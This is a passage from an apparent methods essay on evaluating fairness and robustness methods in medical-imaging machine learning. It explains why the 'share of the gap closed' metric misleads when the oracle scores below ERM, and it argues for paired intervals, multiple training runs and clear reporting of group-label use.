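The first column is the fairest comparison, because FairDisCo also learned each task separately. The last column mostly reflects BiasPruner's ability to retain earlier tasks, which has little to do with group labels. Bayasi and colleagues don't report a share, but a researcher who did could make the method look much better by choosing the weakest baseline.

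### When the oracle falls below ERM

If the oracle does worse than ERM, the denominator is negative and the share ranks methods in the wrong order. This happened on the heart-disease task, where Luo and colleagues predicted risk from abdominal CT scans. The next table includes four other methods they tested without group labels.

| Method | AUROC | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | 74.27 | −18% |
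| Ada-ABC | 74.15 | −17% |
| JTT | 71.34 | 11% |
| D-BAT | 64.52 | 76% |
| LfF | 61.79 | 103% |

LfF had the lowest score but appears to close the whole gap, while the two methods that beat ERM have negative shares. Capping the share at 0% and 100% would be even more misleading, because LfF would look perfect and DFA would look useless.

Luo and colleagues suggest that Group DRO gave too much weight to the minority groups. Only 87 of the 5,227 training patients belonged to the rarest group. Tuning may also have contributed. For each dataset, they set the number of classifiers in Ada-ABC, from 2 to 128, and the weight on disagreement, from 0.1 to 300. They describe no similar search for Group DRO. They also chose every method's final model by overall AUROC, which may not suit a method designed to improve performance on the worst-performing group.

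Ada-ABC beats the oracle, Group DRO, on average only because of the heart-disease task. Across all seven tests, Ada-ABC has a mean AUROC of 80.42 and Group DRO 79.11, which supports the remark that Ada-ABC "could even surpass" Group DRO. Without the heart-disease task, Group DRO leads by 81.95 to 81.47.

The average share also depends on how it is calculated. Ada-ABC appears well short of the oracle when the seven shares are averaged (75%), but well ahead of it when the share is calculated from the mean scores across the seven tests (125%). JTT's headline figure from 2021 is also a mean of shares, although its four gaps were all larger than the pneumothorax gaps here.

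### Raw scores and paired intervals

A study can avoid these problems by reporting the scores of ERM, the method and the oracle, with an interval for each difference between them. The intervals should be paired, because all three models usually make predictions for the same test patients. A patient with an unclear scan tends to lower every model's score, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference. If two scores have standard errors $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

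$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

Suppose the oracle scores three points higher than ERM and each score has a standard error of two points. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 2.8, and the lead could easily be due to chance. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 1.3, and the lead would be fairly clear. A researcher can estimate the standard error of the difference by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the test patients with replacement, scoring both models on that sample and recording the difference.

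Cao and colleagues report paired intervals for their heart-outlining models. For the model trained with a weak consistency penalty and noisy phase, the 95% interval for the Dice score was 0.905 to 0.919 with the true phase and 0.902 to 0.917 with the estimated phase. These intervals overlap almost completely, but the paired interval for the difference was 0.001 to 0.006, which shows a small but consistent loss with the estimated phase. They approximated the intervals from the number of patients and the spread of the scores.

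An interval computed by resampling patients does not cover variation between training runs. Cao and colleagues trained only one of their models three times, and it failed severely with estimated phase in one of those runs. Resampling patients from either of the other two runs would not have revealed this failure. The paper reports the variation between patients, training runs and random phase inputs separately. A study that compares a new method with an oracle needs several training runs of both.

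If the interval for the oracle's lead over ERM includes zero, the study has not established a gap between them, and reporting the share of it that a new method closes would be misleading. If the oracle is clearly worse than ERM, the researchers should report that and check the oracle's tuning before calling it an upper bound. They could also compare the new method with the best of several models trained on group labels.

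### Practices already in use

Some studies already report what group information each method received. The tables in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* have a column headed "Group Info (Train/Val)". Its symbols distinguish methods that use no group labels, train on them, use those in the validation set to retrain part of the model, or use those in the validation set only for tuning or early stopping. According to a note, GSR uses group labels from the validation set, even though it appears in the comparison without group information. Bayasi and colleagues could have used such a column to show that BiasPruner needed no group labels in training but used them in validation.

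The same paper reports results with no, partial and complete knowledge of the groups. On the GRACE heart registry, JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 67.2% when the researchers tuned it without group labels, 86.4% when they knew only age, and 90.2% when they knew age and sex. Accuracy is a poor measure on GRACE, but the comparison still shows how much JTT depends on group labels for tuning. A study that reported only the 90.2% figure would give a hospital with no group labels far too optimistic an estimate.

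The paper also marks which scores the researchers produced themselves and which they copied from earlier work. On Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, JTT's worst-group accuracy is 71.2% without group knowledge and 86.7% with complete knowledge. The second figure comes from the 2021 paper, so some of the difference may be due to different code or training practice.

Two studies are also usefully cautious about small samples. Cao and colleagues give the number of patients in each subgroup, including only 12 women and five patients with poor-quality images, and decline to rank the subgroups by harm. They also state which models they selected using scores with the true phase and which using scores with the estimated phase. In an experiment on breast cancer tissue, Ktena and colleagues compared accuracy between the three training hospitals but did not report a gap between new hospitals, because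 they had only one for validation and one for testing.
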